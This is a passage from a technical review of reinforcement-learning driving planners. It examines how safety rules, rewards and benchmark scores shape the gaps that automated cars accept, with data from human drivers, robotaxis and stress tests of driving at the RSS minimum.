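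For each proposed lane change, the shield predicts where the merging car will be in five steps and which stretch of road each of the other cars will cover in ten. If the predicted position lies on one of those stretches, the shield makes the car brake instead of changing lanes. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the simulation, a car merging at the same speed as the others needs half a second between it and the cars ahead and behind. At 22 m/s, that is 11 m between the cars' reference points, or 6 m of clear road between cars 5 m long. RSS with the 6 m/s² setting would require about 25 m.

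Li and colleagues ran 400 test episodes at each of three traffic densities. The planner merged successfully in at least 99% of them and collided in 0.3% to 0.5%. The average merge took between 11.0 and 11.9 seconds, up to 0.3 seconds longer than with a planner that had neither budget nor shield.

In another comparison, adding only the shield to a planner that already had a budget cut the average cost in the densest traffic from 0.23 to 0.02 and lengthened the average merge by a quarter of a second. The cost covers risky positions as well as collisions, so the shield evidently changed how the car drove. Li and colleagues don't report how often the shield intervened or which gaps the car accepted.

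Retraining the planner with budgets between 0.001 and 0.1 came close to testing the effect of changing the limit. Large budgets raised the average cost considerably but changed the average reward only slightly. The planner therefore took more risk when the budget allowed it, even though this brought very little extra reward, which in constrained optimisation corresponds to a small multiplier on the budget constraint.

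*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* uses a rule closer to RSS. During a lane change, the car must keep a braking distance from the four vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes. The planner's reward is the car's speed as a fraction of the desired speed while all four distances hold, and zero if any of them fails. A gap 20 m above the minimum therefore brings no more reward than one exactly at it.

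The surrounding cars start at 5 to 6 m/s, and the planner's car can reach 10 m/s. A car stuck at 5.5 m/s with safe distances on all sides receives a reward of about 0.55 per step, compared with 1 at full speed, so overtaking is valuable. In ordinary multi-lane traffic, the planner averaged 7.34 m/s without a collision, which suggests it overtook often.

When the same method merged from a ramp, it had no collisions and succeeded in 89.8% of attempts. The other attempts may have failed because the rule blocked every opening, the planner waited too long, or the traffic left no room, but the study doesn't separate these cases. Ten people also drove under the same conditions in a driving simulator, but the study compares their speed and safety with the planner's, not their gaps.

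Schester (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner for ramp entry with no rule for how much distance the merging car must keep. The planner controls only the car's speed. It gains 1,000 points for a merge, loses at least 100,000 for a collision and loses a few whenever it accelerates or brakes. It therefore gets no reward for leaving extra room, and loses a few points if it has to change speed to do so.

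In tests with two traffic cars, the gap between them ranged from 5 m, the length of the merging car, to 100 m. No collisions occurred on ramps of 60 m or longer. On ramps of 40 m or shorter, collisions became common from some starting positions, but even an ideal driver could not have avoided many of them. With a second merging car ahead and a full stream of traffic, collisions occurred in up to 60% of tests from some starting positions on a 50 m ramp.

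Because Schester reports only collisions, these results cannot show where the planner settled.

### A gap measured after joining a platoon

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (Yin, Kasmi and Farhi, 2026) measured the front gap. In its simulation, a car in a mixed lane has to move into the next lane behind a platoon, which is a line of automated cars that drive close together at one speed. Every half-second, the car's planner either changes lanes or adjusts the car's speed.

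The planner earns 100 points for joining. It loses 2 points for each metre of front gap below 10 m and half a point for each metre above 20 m, with no gap penalty in between. It also loses 100 points if the time to collision with the car ahead or the next platoon behind is under two seconds.

Yin and colleagues trained planners with three learning algorithms. With all three, the average gap after the lane change was mostly between 10 and 20 m. The reward appears to have determined the gap, as it did in the car-following experiments that rewarded a particular headway. Yin and colleagues measured most distances from the front of one car to the front of the next, so the clear road between the cars may have been about 5 m shorter.

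Two of the three algorithms discounted later rewards by 10% per half-second, which strongly favoured joining quickly. The 100-point bonus is worth 81 points to a car that waits one second and 35 to a car that waits five. Joining with a 5 m gap carries a 10-point penalty, so taking a short gap immediately is better than waiting a second for a 10 m gap if the collision risk is the same. But a collision loses 10,000 points, so an extra collision risk of 0.1% is enough to make waiting the better choice. The gap that such a planner accepts could therefore depend heavily on how often short gaps lead to collisions in the simulated traffic.

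In a separate test, Yin and colleagues removed the time-to-collision penalty from the reward and enforced the same thresholds with a shield, with the platoon lane at its busiest, 2,000 vehicles an hour. Collisions fell almost to zero, and the cars abandoned between 2.8% and 8.3% of joins. Yin and colleagues report that most of the abandoned joins would otherwise have ended in a collision or succeeded with a dangerously short time-to-collision. The shield was therefore blocking joins that the planners had chosen to make, at least some of the time.

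However, the measured gaps and the abandoned joins can't be combined into a measure of slack, because the gaps come from planners without the shield. The shield also limits time-to-collision rather than distance, so calculating slack would require the speeds at each join as well as the gaps. For example, at a closing speed of 5 m/s, a time-to-collision of two seconds corresponds to a gap of 10 m.

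A stricter kind of rule uses set-based prediction, which considers every position that other road users could occupy. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier planner by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff that used this method and completed 75% to 88% of its lane-change goals without collisions. The success rate may be lower because the rule forbids many openings, but the tasks and traffic also differed.

### The trade-off between time and collisions

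An older experiment shows more clearly what a reward and a rule each contribute. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, with another car and a pedestrian nearby. As in a merge, the planner had to choose when to go.

Bouton and colleagues gave the planner 1 point for completing the turn. They varied the collision penalty from 1 to 5 points and the penalty for each step from 0 to 0.05. Heavier collision penalties made the planner safer, and heavier step penalties made it faster but riskier. With the collision penalty at 5, the car never left its starting position. When a single reward weighs safety against progress, a penalty large enough to prevent collisions can also make standing still the best policy.

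They then added a mask meant to allow only actions that leave more than a 99.99% chance of completing the turn without a collision. The results come from 10,000 simulated turns.

| Planner | Mask | Collisions | Average steps to complete the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | No | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Trained | Yes | 0.00% | 28.5 |
| Random choice of permitted actions | Yes | 0.00% | 87.3 |
| Hand-written rules | No | 3.62% | 42.1 |

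The trained planner took 28% longer with the mask than without it, probably because the mask ruled out some of the faster choices. Differences in training could explain part of this, since the masked planner was faster in a simpler test with only a pedestrian.

The comparison between the two masked planners is more informative. Both had the same permitted actions and neither collided, but the random planner took three times as long as the trained one. The reward, rather than the mask alone, shortened the time by training the planner to make fuller use of the permitted actions. Bouton and colleagues measured time, though, and a planner can save time without passing closer to other road users.

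### What human drivers accept

Human drivers also take short gaps. Wang checked whether 12,380 lane changes and 4,604 ramp merges recorded on German motorways complied with the lane-change rule. The table shows the share that complied with the follower's assumed braking fixed at 6 m/s² and the leader's varied.

| Assumed braking of the leader | Lane changes within the rule | Ramp merges within the rule |
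|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 87.7% | 92.8% |
| 8 m/s² | 77.5% | 84.6% |
| 10 m/s² | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| 12 m/s² | 51.1% | 66.2% |

Neither set of recordings contains an accident. Wang's rule is more lenient than RSS because it assumes that the follower doesn't accelerate before it brakes. As printed, the formula also assumes that the leader keeps its speed until the follower reacts. By this formula, two cars at 30 m/s need about 19 m between them if the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s², compared with 39 m in the earlier RSS example. Fewer of these drivers would have complied with full RSS.

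If a planner copied these drivers perfectly, the rule would block about one lane change in eight at the mildest setting in the table and nearly half at the strictest. Many of the remaining gaps might be close to the minimum, even though the planner had no reward for speed. A study that finds a planner leaving gaps near the minimum should therefore compare them with the gaps that people accept on the same road. Li and colleagues compared their planner's speed and steering with those of a person who steered by keyboard, and found that the planner merged faster, but they did not compare gaps.

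Human behaviour can also influence where developers set the limit. For junctions, Wang measured the time between one car leaving the area where two paths cross and the next car's earliest possible arrival. This gap was more than half a second in 81.4% of 4,057 recorded crossings, and Wang chose half a second as the minimum to avoid making the rule too conservative. A planner that always left only this minimum would have a smaller margin than drivers left in about four out of five of those crossings.

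### Short gaps in dense traffic

A planner might also take short gaps because there are no longer ones in dense traffic. In Schester's tests, the traffic cars stay at least 0.8 s apart. At 30 m/s an opening can therefore be as short as 24 m, which leaves a 5 m car in the middle with 9.5 m on each side, or about 0.3 s. Schester cites a study of driver behaviour in which fewer than 3% of drivers keep a gap below 0.5 s. Whatever its reward, a planner could not enter a 24 m opening with an ordinary gap on both sides unless another driver made room. Under RSS it could not enter at all, since even the 6 m/s² setting requires 78 m plus the length of the car.

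Li and colleagues' traffic has the same problem. At 22 m/s, their formula spaces cars between 11 and 22 m apart, plus a fixed safety distance, while the shield needs about 22 m between the car ahead and the car behind. Many openings would therefore have been barely long enough or too short. It is also unclear which traffic level was the tightest. The formula gives the longest spacing to the traffic they label as high density, but merging took longer at that level, as would be expected in dense traffic.

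The same planner with the same reward can appear to drive much closer to the limit in dense traffic than in light traffic. Suppose the lengths of the openings follow an exponential distribution and the planner always takes the first one that the rule permits. If openings average 10 m, 63% of those it takes will be within 10 m of the minimum length, compared with 18% if they average 50 m.

Some evidence suggests that density isn't the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues measured joining gaps that stayed between 10 and 20 m when traffic in both lanes increased together, although the gaps were slightly longer when the platoon lane was quiet. In Wang's recordings, drivers merging from a ramp complied with the rule more often than drivers changing lanes, even though merging drivers must find an opening before the lane ends. The two sets of recordings come from different roads, so this comparison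 is only suggestive.

To separate the two explanations, a study would have to record the openings a planner passed up as well as those it took. None of these studies reports both, or plots accepted gaps against the permitted minimum. Researchers could group openings by the slack at both ends and calculate the share of each group that the planner accepted. If acceptance jumps from zero to nearly 100% at the minimum, the planner applies no stricter standard. If it rises gradually over the next 20 m, the planner is rejecting permitted openings because they are too tight. Denser traffic changes how many openings fall into each group, but should have much less effect on the share accepted within a group.

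The researchers could then retrain the planner in the same traffic with a smaller penalty for waiting. If it stops merging into tight openings that it used to enter, the reward caused the short gaps. The researchers could also record where the car ends up in long openings only. If it enters a 200 m opening and leaves only the minimum gap to the car behind, dense traffic cannot be the reason, because there was room for a longer gap.

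## Closed-loop benchmarks and vehicles on the road

Benchmarks built on recorded traffic score many planners by the same published rules, and developers now train planners on those scores. If training pushes planners towards whatever minimum margin applies, a planner trained on a benchmark that sets such a minimum should keep margins just above it.

### How benchmarks score closeness

In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) released the nuPlan benchmark, which they built from 1,282 hours of human driving they collected in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In a closed-loop test, the planner takes over one car in a recorded scene for 15 seconds. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or use a car-following formula that lets them brake for the planner's car.

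The score includes a pass-or-fail term for time-to-collision, which is 1 if the lowest time-to-collision during the drive is above 0.95 seconds and 0 otherwise (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*). The term has a weight of 5 out of 16, the same as progress along the route, while speed-limit compliance has 4 and comfort 2. The whole score is zero if the planner is at fault in a collision with another vehicle. *ASSCG* (2026), which tests a planner that uses a language model, still applies the 0.95-second threshold.

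NAVSIM, a later benchmark, uses part of the same recordings. The planner receives sensor data and produces a single four-second plan, which the benchmark simulates without letting the planner react. NAVSIM's threshold is 0.9 seconds, and the term has a weight of 5 out of 12, according to *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024).

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that is closer to a closed-loop test. The planner must also plan from artificial camera views around the place where the recorded driver ended up, and the other vehicles react. Time-to-collision is still pass-or-fail, but the new version waives a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. A planner can therefore fall below the threshold without penalty in scenes where the human did.

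None of the standard metrics in Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, measures how close vehicles come to each other. *Waymax* (2023) defines a collision as an overlap between the outlines of two vehicles, so passing 10 cm from another car counts the same as passing 10 m from it.

The next table compares nuPlan's threshold with the RSS minimum, assuming follower braking of 6 m/s² and the other values from the earlier example.

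| Follower's speed | Leader's speed | Gap needed to pass nuPlan's test | RSS minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | Any gap above zero | 39 m |
| 15 m/s | 15 m/s | Any gap above zero | 15 m |
| 15 m/s | 10 m/s | 4.8 m | 23 m |
| 15 m/s | 0 | 14.3 m | 29 m |

A car that follows at a steady speed passes at any distance, because the threshold matters only while the car is closing in. Even then, the required margin is small. A car that brakes steadily at 2 m/s² behind a stationary vehicle passes if it stops about a metre short.

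Both benchmarks also exclude vehicles behind the planner's car when they calculate time-to-collision, and nuPlan does not penalize the planner when its car is hit from behind. A planner that has moved into a lane just ahead of a faster car therefore loses no points for the short rear gap. In theory, a reward for speed should shorten this gap the most.

### What extra distance is worth

Once a plan passes the time-to-collision check, leaving more distance doesn't raise its score on that term. If two plans both pass and are otherwise equal, the one that makes more progress scores higher, even if the other leaves 20 m more room. Each percentage point of progress adds 0.3 points out of 100 in nuPlan and 0.4 in NAVSIM.

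Short tests exaggerate the benefit of closing a gap, as the 50-second training episode did in the earlier example. At 15 m/s, moving up by 10 m adds 4.4% to the distance covered in 15 seconds, which raises the nuPlan score by up to 1.4 points. In a four-second NAVSIM plan, moving up by 3 m can raise the score by 2.1 points.

The two benchmarks cap this benefit differently. In nuPlan, a planner gets full marks for progress once it has gone as far as the recorded driver, so a planner that already keeps up gains nothing by moving closer. NAVSIM measures progress against a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports a progress score of only 87.5% for the recorded human drivers, which accounts for almost all of the gap between their total score of 94.8 and a perfect 100. Optimising a planner for NAVSIM therefore favours covering more ground in four seconds than a person would.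 This does not necessarily mean tailgating, because PDM-Closed's car-following formula uses a target headway of 1.5 seconds.

NAVSIM's results also give a baseline for planners that were not trained on the benchmark score. Four planners trained to imitate human drivers passed the time-to-collision test in 92.4% to 93.0% of scenes, compared with 100% for the human drivers. The human result is perfect because the designers removed every scene in which the human scored below 80, and failing this test limits the score to 58. Before this filtering, humans passed in 97.9% of a larger set of scenes. The imitating planners thus probably came too close somewhat more often than the people they copied. Their training did not reward progress, so error is a likelier explanation than a preference for short gaps.

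The difference between the planner and human drivers is smaller in nuPlan. Dauner and colleagues tested PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed, in 1,118 scenes. It passed 93% of them, and the recorded humans passed 94%.

Karnchanachari and colleagues found that nuPlan's score favours conservative driving, since planners that avoid collisions and stay on the road can outscore planners that drive more like people. This is consistent with how the score is calculated, as long as planners still crash in a few percent of scenes. A crash reduces the score for that scene to zero, and this loss is far larger than any gain from a slightly shorter gap. The incentive to drive with shorter gaps should matter more as crashes become rare.

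### Planners trained on the score

Developers have turned these scores into rewards in several ways. Plan-R1, which learns from nuPlan recordings, gives time-to-collision half the weight in the weighted part of its reward and progress a tenth. Qwen-Drive gives progress more weight than time-to-collision, 6 to 4, and adds a reward for staying near the recorded driver's path. *MTDrive* (2026) describes a planner that revises its plan after receiving written feedback on the safety terms the plan violated. A plan just above the time-to-collision threshold receives no feedback about its distance.

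*CaRL* (2025) tried a reward that combines its terms in the same proportions as nuPlan's score. The paper recommends this reward only for getting the highest nuPlan result, not as a general way to train a driver, which suggests that a reward can suit the benchmark better than it suits driving.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) treats the benchmark score as a possible case of Goodhart's law and compares released planners before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the planners' NAVSIM scores out of 100 and the share of plans that passed a lane-keeping test. A plan fails if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds outside a junction. The original NAVSIM score does not include lane keeping.

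| Planner | Score, imitation | Score, reinforcement learning | Lane keeping, imitation | Lane keeping, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 86.3 | 90.5 | 86.0% | 80.2% |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 86.9 | 90.3 | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 | 90.5 | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| DiffusionDrive, versions 1 and 2 | 88.1 | 90.9 | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| NoRD | 73.8 | 84.6 | 81.3% | 82.7% |

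All five planners improved their score, but four became worse at keeping to the lane. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory predicts this kind of decline when an unscored quantity competes with a scored one. NoRD is the exception, perhaps because it started much lower and had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving.

The main comparisons cover lane position, smoothness and acceleration but not the gap to the car ahead. They also include plan length, which limits how much the average gap can have changed. Reinforcement learning made Qwen-Drive's average four-second plan 0.40 m longer and NoRD's 0.66 m shorter. If all of Qwen-Drive's plans grew by the same amount, a following gap would be only 0.4 m smaller by the end of the plan, but the change could be larger in scenes with a car ahead.

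Comfort is a better test of whether planners move to a pass-or-fail threshold, because Zhu, Qu and colleagues measured it continuously. They calculated what fraction of each limit on acceleration, jerk and turning the cars used. In difficult NAVSIM scenes, both versions of DiffusionDrive and the human drivers stayed far inside the limits, reaching on average about a third of the most heavily used one. In nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's average peak jerk slightly, by 0.14 to 0.21 m/s³, or 3% to 5% of the permitted value.

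This agrees with the training experiments in which the reward rather than the limit determined the gap. Harsh movement earns nothing by itself, so the comfort limit does not constrain the planner. The simulated controller also smooths the motion before the benchmark scores it. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive's planned peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the peak the simulated car reached rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

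Developers also often keep a fine-tuned planner close to human driving. The planner in *AXE* (2026) chooses from 8,192 trajectories based on recorded driving, and its training penalises departures from the original imitation policy. It ranks trajectories by collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress and imitation, with no separate term for distance. Such a planner might keep an ordinary gap only because the drivers it learned from did.

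### Planners that learn without recordings

Planners trained from scratch in simulation have more freedom to learn short margins. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested planners trained by self-play in Waymax. The better one drove 20% farther in total than the human drivers in the recordings. In 18% of the 56 failures examined, the car drove too close to the edge of the road and hit it. In another 14%, it turned away from a nearby edge too sharply, and its rear end hit the edge.

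About a third of these failures therefore began with the car near a boundary that is scored as all-or-nothing. This resembles driving at a limit, where small errors cause failure, but the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how much room the planner usually left. The boundary is also a road edge, so these cases don't show how much room the planner leaves around other cars.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained a planner with a simple reward for reaching a goal without leaving the road or colliding. It did better than a rule-based planner in scenes that required interaction with other drivers, but worse in routine scenes. The study describes the learned planner as assertive and combines it with the rule-based planner's scoring to improve safety. Assertiveness may be useful at a busy junction, so accepting a short gap there is not necessarily a fault.

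### When plans pass but the drive goes wrong

Zhu, Qu and colleagues also found that some gains depended on how the simulator carried out the plans. They ran the planners through 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half-second. In one setting a controller smoothed each plan while tracking it, and in the other the car followed the plan exactly.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score from 69.7 to 83.4 with the controller. When the car followed the model's plans exactly, the same training lowered the score from 78.7 to 39.8 and raised the number of scenes in which the car left the road from 26 to 111. Both versions of ReCogDrive also improved with the controller and got worse without it, while NoRD improved in both settings.

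In an earlier set of runs without the controller, 83% of Qwen-Drive's plans predicted that the car would slow down between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan raised the speed predicted for the same moment by 2.2 m/s on average, which repeatedly delayed braking. The same delay behind another vehicle could shorten the gap even though each plan appears to leave enough room, so a benchmark that scores one plan at a time would miss the problem.

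A better closeness score would help only if it kept rising as the margin grew past the bare minimum. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses a graded score that gives half marks for half a second to collision, but it gives full marks from one second, so longer margins earn nothing extra. *RAPiD* (2026) trains part of its planner on a score that also penalises driving too close to the vehicle ahead, to favour larger margins. Comparing its following distances with and without that penalty would show how much the score matters.

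Researchers could also report the distances directly. *TreeIRL* (2025) measures the smallest projected time-to-collision in each nuPlan drive, which is more informative than a pass rate but does not show the car's usual following distance.

### Following distances on the road

Public recordings of robotaxis rarely isolate the gaps that the automated car chose. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) compared five sets of recordings and found that headways were longer on average and varied more in the Waymo and Lyft data than in two sets from free-flowing motorways. But the Waymo and Lyft recordings come from city streets and include both human-driven and automated vehicles, so the roads or the human drivers could explain the difference.

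*Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) separated automated from human-driven cars in its analysis of headways between cars leaving a queue at traffic lights. It had 1,788 cases of one human driver following another but only 169 of an automated car following a human. These headways also reflect how promptly a car starts, which is different from the distance it keeps at a steady speed.

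*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports headways far above any plausible minimum in 120 runs of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, behind another vehicle. The system's smallest headway while cruising ranged from 5.54 to 9.40 seconds, with a median of 8.51. The paper treats headways above 2.2 seconds as longer than normal. At 10 m/s, the median would be a gap of 85 m. The system never hit the leading vehicle and always stopped at least 7.42 m behind it.

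This shows that an automated vehicle can stay well inside its safety limits. It is weak evidence against the idea that training leads planners to those limits, because Autoware's standard planner is largely hand-engineered and the long headways probably reflect its settings.

### Gaps that other drivers choose

The largest published measurement for a robotaxi covers cut-ins, where the other driver chooses the gap. In 25,906 recorded scenes from American cities, Alhuraish and colleagues found 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars and 3,172 ahead of human-driven ones. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of Waymo's cars and 9.57 m ahead of the others. The difference is proportionally larger in time, because the cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars happened at higher speeds. Dividing the median gaps by the following cars' approximate speeds gives about 0.6 seconds for Waymo's cars and 1.0 second for the others.

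Speed does not explain the whole difference in distance. When the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median distances were 7.51 m and 9.25 m. However, cut-ins at less than 5 m were rarer ahead of Waymo's cars, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may exploit a car they expect to give way, or may trust it to brake smoothly. They also say the smaller number of cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars is consistent with longer following gaps. That inference is doubtful because each scene has only one Waymo car but can have many human-driven cars for others to cut in front of.

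These short gaps show that the robotaxi often has to recover from one, but they don't show what gap it would have chosen. In the two seconds after a cut-in, Waymo's cars typically slowed by 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars. For Waymo's cars, that is average braking of only about 0.3 m/s². In over 90% of cases, the car cutting in was travelling at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap would often have grown without hard braking.

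### Why road data cannot identify the limit

An outsider needs the envelope's settings to calculate slack, but companies rarely publish them. Mobileye, for example, gives the RSS distance formula on its website but no values for response time or braking. With the earlier RSS settings, the gap in the median Waymo cut-in would be about 1 m too short if the envelope assumes follower braking of 6 m/s², and almost 9 m too short if it assumes 4 m/s². Waymo may use a different kind of rule.

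Even if a car's gap matched a known minimum, training might not be the cause. An engineer might have chosen the distance, or a conventional safety layer might have overruled a learned planner that would have driven closer. A company can also shorten the following distance by hand if its cars drive too cautiously. In driver-assistance systems, the driver usually selects one of several following distances, so a short gap may reflect the driver's preference.

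Karnchanachari and colleagues note that most comparable datasets, including Waymo's, mix manual and automated driving. Unless a recording identifies which is which, some of its "automated" gaps may be human ones. The recordings used for the cut-in study also last only 9.1 seconds each, which is too short to show what gap a car settles into after another vehicle pulls in ahead.

Longer recordings could still narrow down the explanation, because different rules produce different patterns of gaps. A fixed headway of one second gives a gap of 15 m at 15 m/s and 30 m at 30 m/s. An RSS minimum with follower braking of 6 m/s² also gives 15 m at 15 m/s, but 39 m at 30 m/s. If the leader slows from 15 to 10 m/s while the follower stays at 15 m/s, the fixed-headway gap stays at 15 m and the RSS minimum rises to 23 m. A robotaxi whose shortest steady gaps followed the RSS pattern would probably be driving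 at an RSS-type limit.

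## Stress tests: what driving at the minimum costs

A car following at exactly the RSS minimum has no room for error if the worst case occurs. In the 79 m example, both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the follower responds within 0.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s². If it takes 0.7 s to respond instead, the required distance rises to about 88.5 m, and in the assumed worst case a car following at 79 m hits the stopped leader at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h). About 9.4 m of extra distance would have prevented the collision.

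The shortfall is larger than the 6 m the car covers in 0.2 s because, in the worst case, the car keeps accelerating during the delay. It then starts braking from a higher speed and needs another 3 m to stop.

If the gap is too short by a distance $s$ and the leader has already stopped, the follower hits it at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,b_r\,s}$$

where $b_r$ is the follower's braking rate. Because of the square root, even small shortfalls matter. The first missing metre means an impact at 2.8 m/s, and the next eight metres together add 5.7 m/s. The table applies the formula to other errors, one at a time, for a car that believes it is at the 79 m minimum.

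| What differs from the assumption | Shortfall, or slack needed | Impact speed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads the gap 2 m too long | 2.0 m | 4.0 m/s |
| The leader is travelling at 29 m/s, not 30 | 3.7 m | 5.4 m/s |
| The leader brakes at 9 m/s², not 8 | 6.3 m | 7.1 m/s |
| The follower responds in 0.7 s, not 0.5 | 9.4 m | 8.7 m/s |
| The follower brakes at 3.5 m/s², not 4 | 17.2 m | 11.0 m/s |

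These collisions happen only if the leader brakes as hard as possible while the follower accelerates throughout its response time. On a dry road the follower might also brake at 8 m/s², so a 27 m gap would be enough even with the slower response. The 79 m gap therefore often includes a large reserve, but that reserve shrinks on a slippery road.

### Sensing, road conditions and delay

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that RSS needs correct measurements as well as correct physics. It also warns that a change in the surroundings can make a situation unsafe even though every car has followed the rules. Suppose both cars in the 79 m example start down a 5% slope. Gravity reduces each car's braking by about 0.5 m/s², which raises the required distance to about 92 m. A car following at the old minimum is then about 13 m too close.

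Planning for the worst conditions everywhere would avoid this, but according to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, people probably wouldn't want to use such a car, since an icy hill requires a far longer gap than flat, dry pavement. Covering all five errors in the table at once would take a gap of about 118 m, one and a half times the original minimum.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) is more optimistic, because many sensing errors are harmless by its standard. It counts a sensing failure as relevant to safety only if the failure stops the car from following the safety rules. Missing an object 50 m off the side of the road, for example, would not count, because the object would not change what the car had to do.

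The number of harmless errors depends on slack, however. If a car has 20 m of slack, it is still safe after overestimating the gap by 2 m. With no slack, the same error hides the fact that the car should already be responding. Driving at the minimum therefore makes many otherwise harmless errors relevant to safety.

The same reasoning applies to an estimate in *Vision Zero* (2019), which proposes a variant of RSS for driver assistance. The paper estimates that the system would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, assuming that failures such as sensing errors and software bugs occur in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations. Because these figures are percentages, the number of remaining crashes also depends on how many dangerous situations arise. A car following at the minimum distance enters one whenever the car ahead slows slightly, so the system has to respond far more often, although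 few of these situations would end in a crash even if it failed.

One remedy is to increase the minimum distance whenever the car responds more slowly. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* does this for cars that send some of their computing, such as trajectory planning, to a remote server. The wireless link adds delay, so the method calculates RSS distances with a longer response time while the car is using the server. It also adds a "guarded" state between safe and dangerous.

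Suppose the car responds in 0.5 s with its own computer and 0.7 s with the server, and needs 0.05 s to switch back. At 30 m/s with the 4 m/s² setting, the server may plan normally at gaps above 88.5 m. Between 88.5 m and about 81.5 m, the situation is guarded. The server keeps planning, but the car starts its own planner at a reduced rate and prepares it to brake. Below 81.5 m, the car takes over and responds.

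The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real car, and reported that it was safer than existing offloading systems. They expect the car to use the server less often as a result. The method removes the mismatch between assumed and actual delay as long as the car knows its delay, but a planner can still settle at the new minimum.

### Observation errors and constrained planners

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct experiments on errors near a limit in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They studied planners trained under a cost budget, starting with a theoretical argument. They call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy within the budget. Every tempting policy must therefore exceed the budget.

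If tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy uses its whole budget on average. The proof resembles the blending argument of Fan and colleagues, but here the planner makes a weighted random choice between two policies at the start of each drive and follows the chosen one throughout. Liu and colleagues concluded that the best permitted policy is fragile, because any observation error that raises its expected cost puts it over budget.

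They then considered which errors do the most damage. An adversary may change what the planner observes, within a fixed range, but not the world itself. One attack chooses the errors that raise the expected cost most, and the other chooses those that raise the expected *reward* most. The second attack can also push the planner over the budget. If the errors make the best permitted policy earn more than before, it is now behaving like a tempting policy, so it must be over the budget. A developer who monitored only the reward would mistake this for an improvement.

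A following car whose reward favours short gaps makes this kind of error when it overestimates the gap. It then moves closer, earning more reward but becoming less safe. When it underestimates the gap, it drops back and loses reward. Liu and colleagues also tested errors chosen to lower the reward, and the planners' average cost stayed below the limit.

They also derived an upper bound on the extra cost from an error at a single step:

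$$\text{extra cost} \le 2L\varepsilon\, C_m\Big(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

Here $L$ measures how sharply the policy's actions change with its observations, $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error, $C_m$ is the highest cost of one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The term $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe situation at the next step. Liu and colleagues took this term as a reason to keep a safe distance from such situations. But the bound is too loose to show how much distance helps, because with their discount factor of 0.995, the second term in the brackets is 199, while $p_s$ cannot exceed 1.

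In the experiments, a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" learned two tasks. The Run task rewarded them for moving fast between two boundaries, and each step outside the boundaries or above a speed limit counted as one violation. The Circle task rewarded them for following a circle that extended beyond the permitted area. The limit was 5 violations per episode, and episodes lasted 100 to 300 steps. The errors could change each number in the observation by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the others, in the simulator's units.

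The table gives the average cost per episode. The "worst attack" columns use whichever of the two attacks caused the higher cost. The last two columns show results for planners trained while the reward-raising attack altered their observations.

| Task | No errors | Random errors | Worst attack | Worst attack after defensive training | Reward lost through defensive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
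| Car, Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, Run | 0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Ant, Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34% |

Without errors, every planner stayed within the cost limit, and four of the six used little or none of it. But a robot driving just below the speed limit incurs no cost, so a low cost doesn't show that a planner kept well away from danger. The car in the Run task seems to have driven just below the speed limit. Random errors alone pushed it over a limit about 17 times in 200 steps. Under attack, it broke a limit for most of the episode but earned only 11% more reward, which in this task mainly measures progress. If the violations were for speeding, the car's usual speed must have been close to the speed limit.

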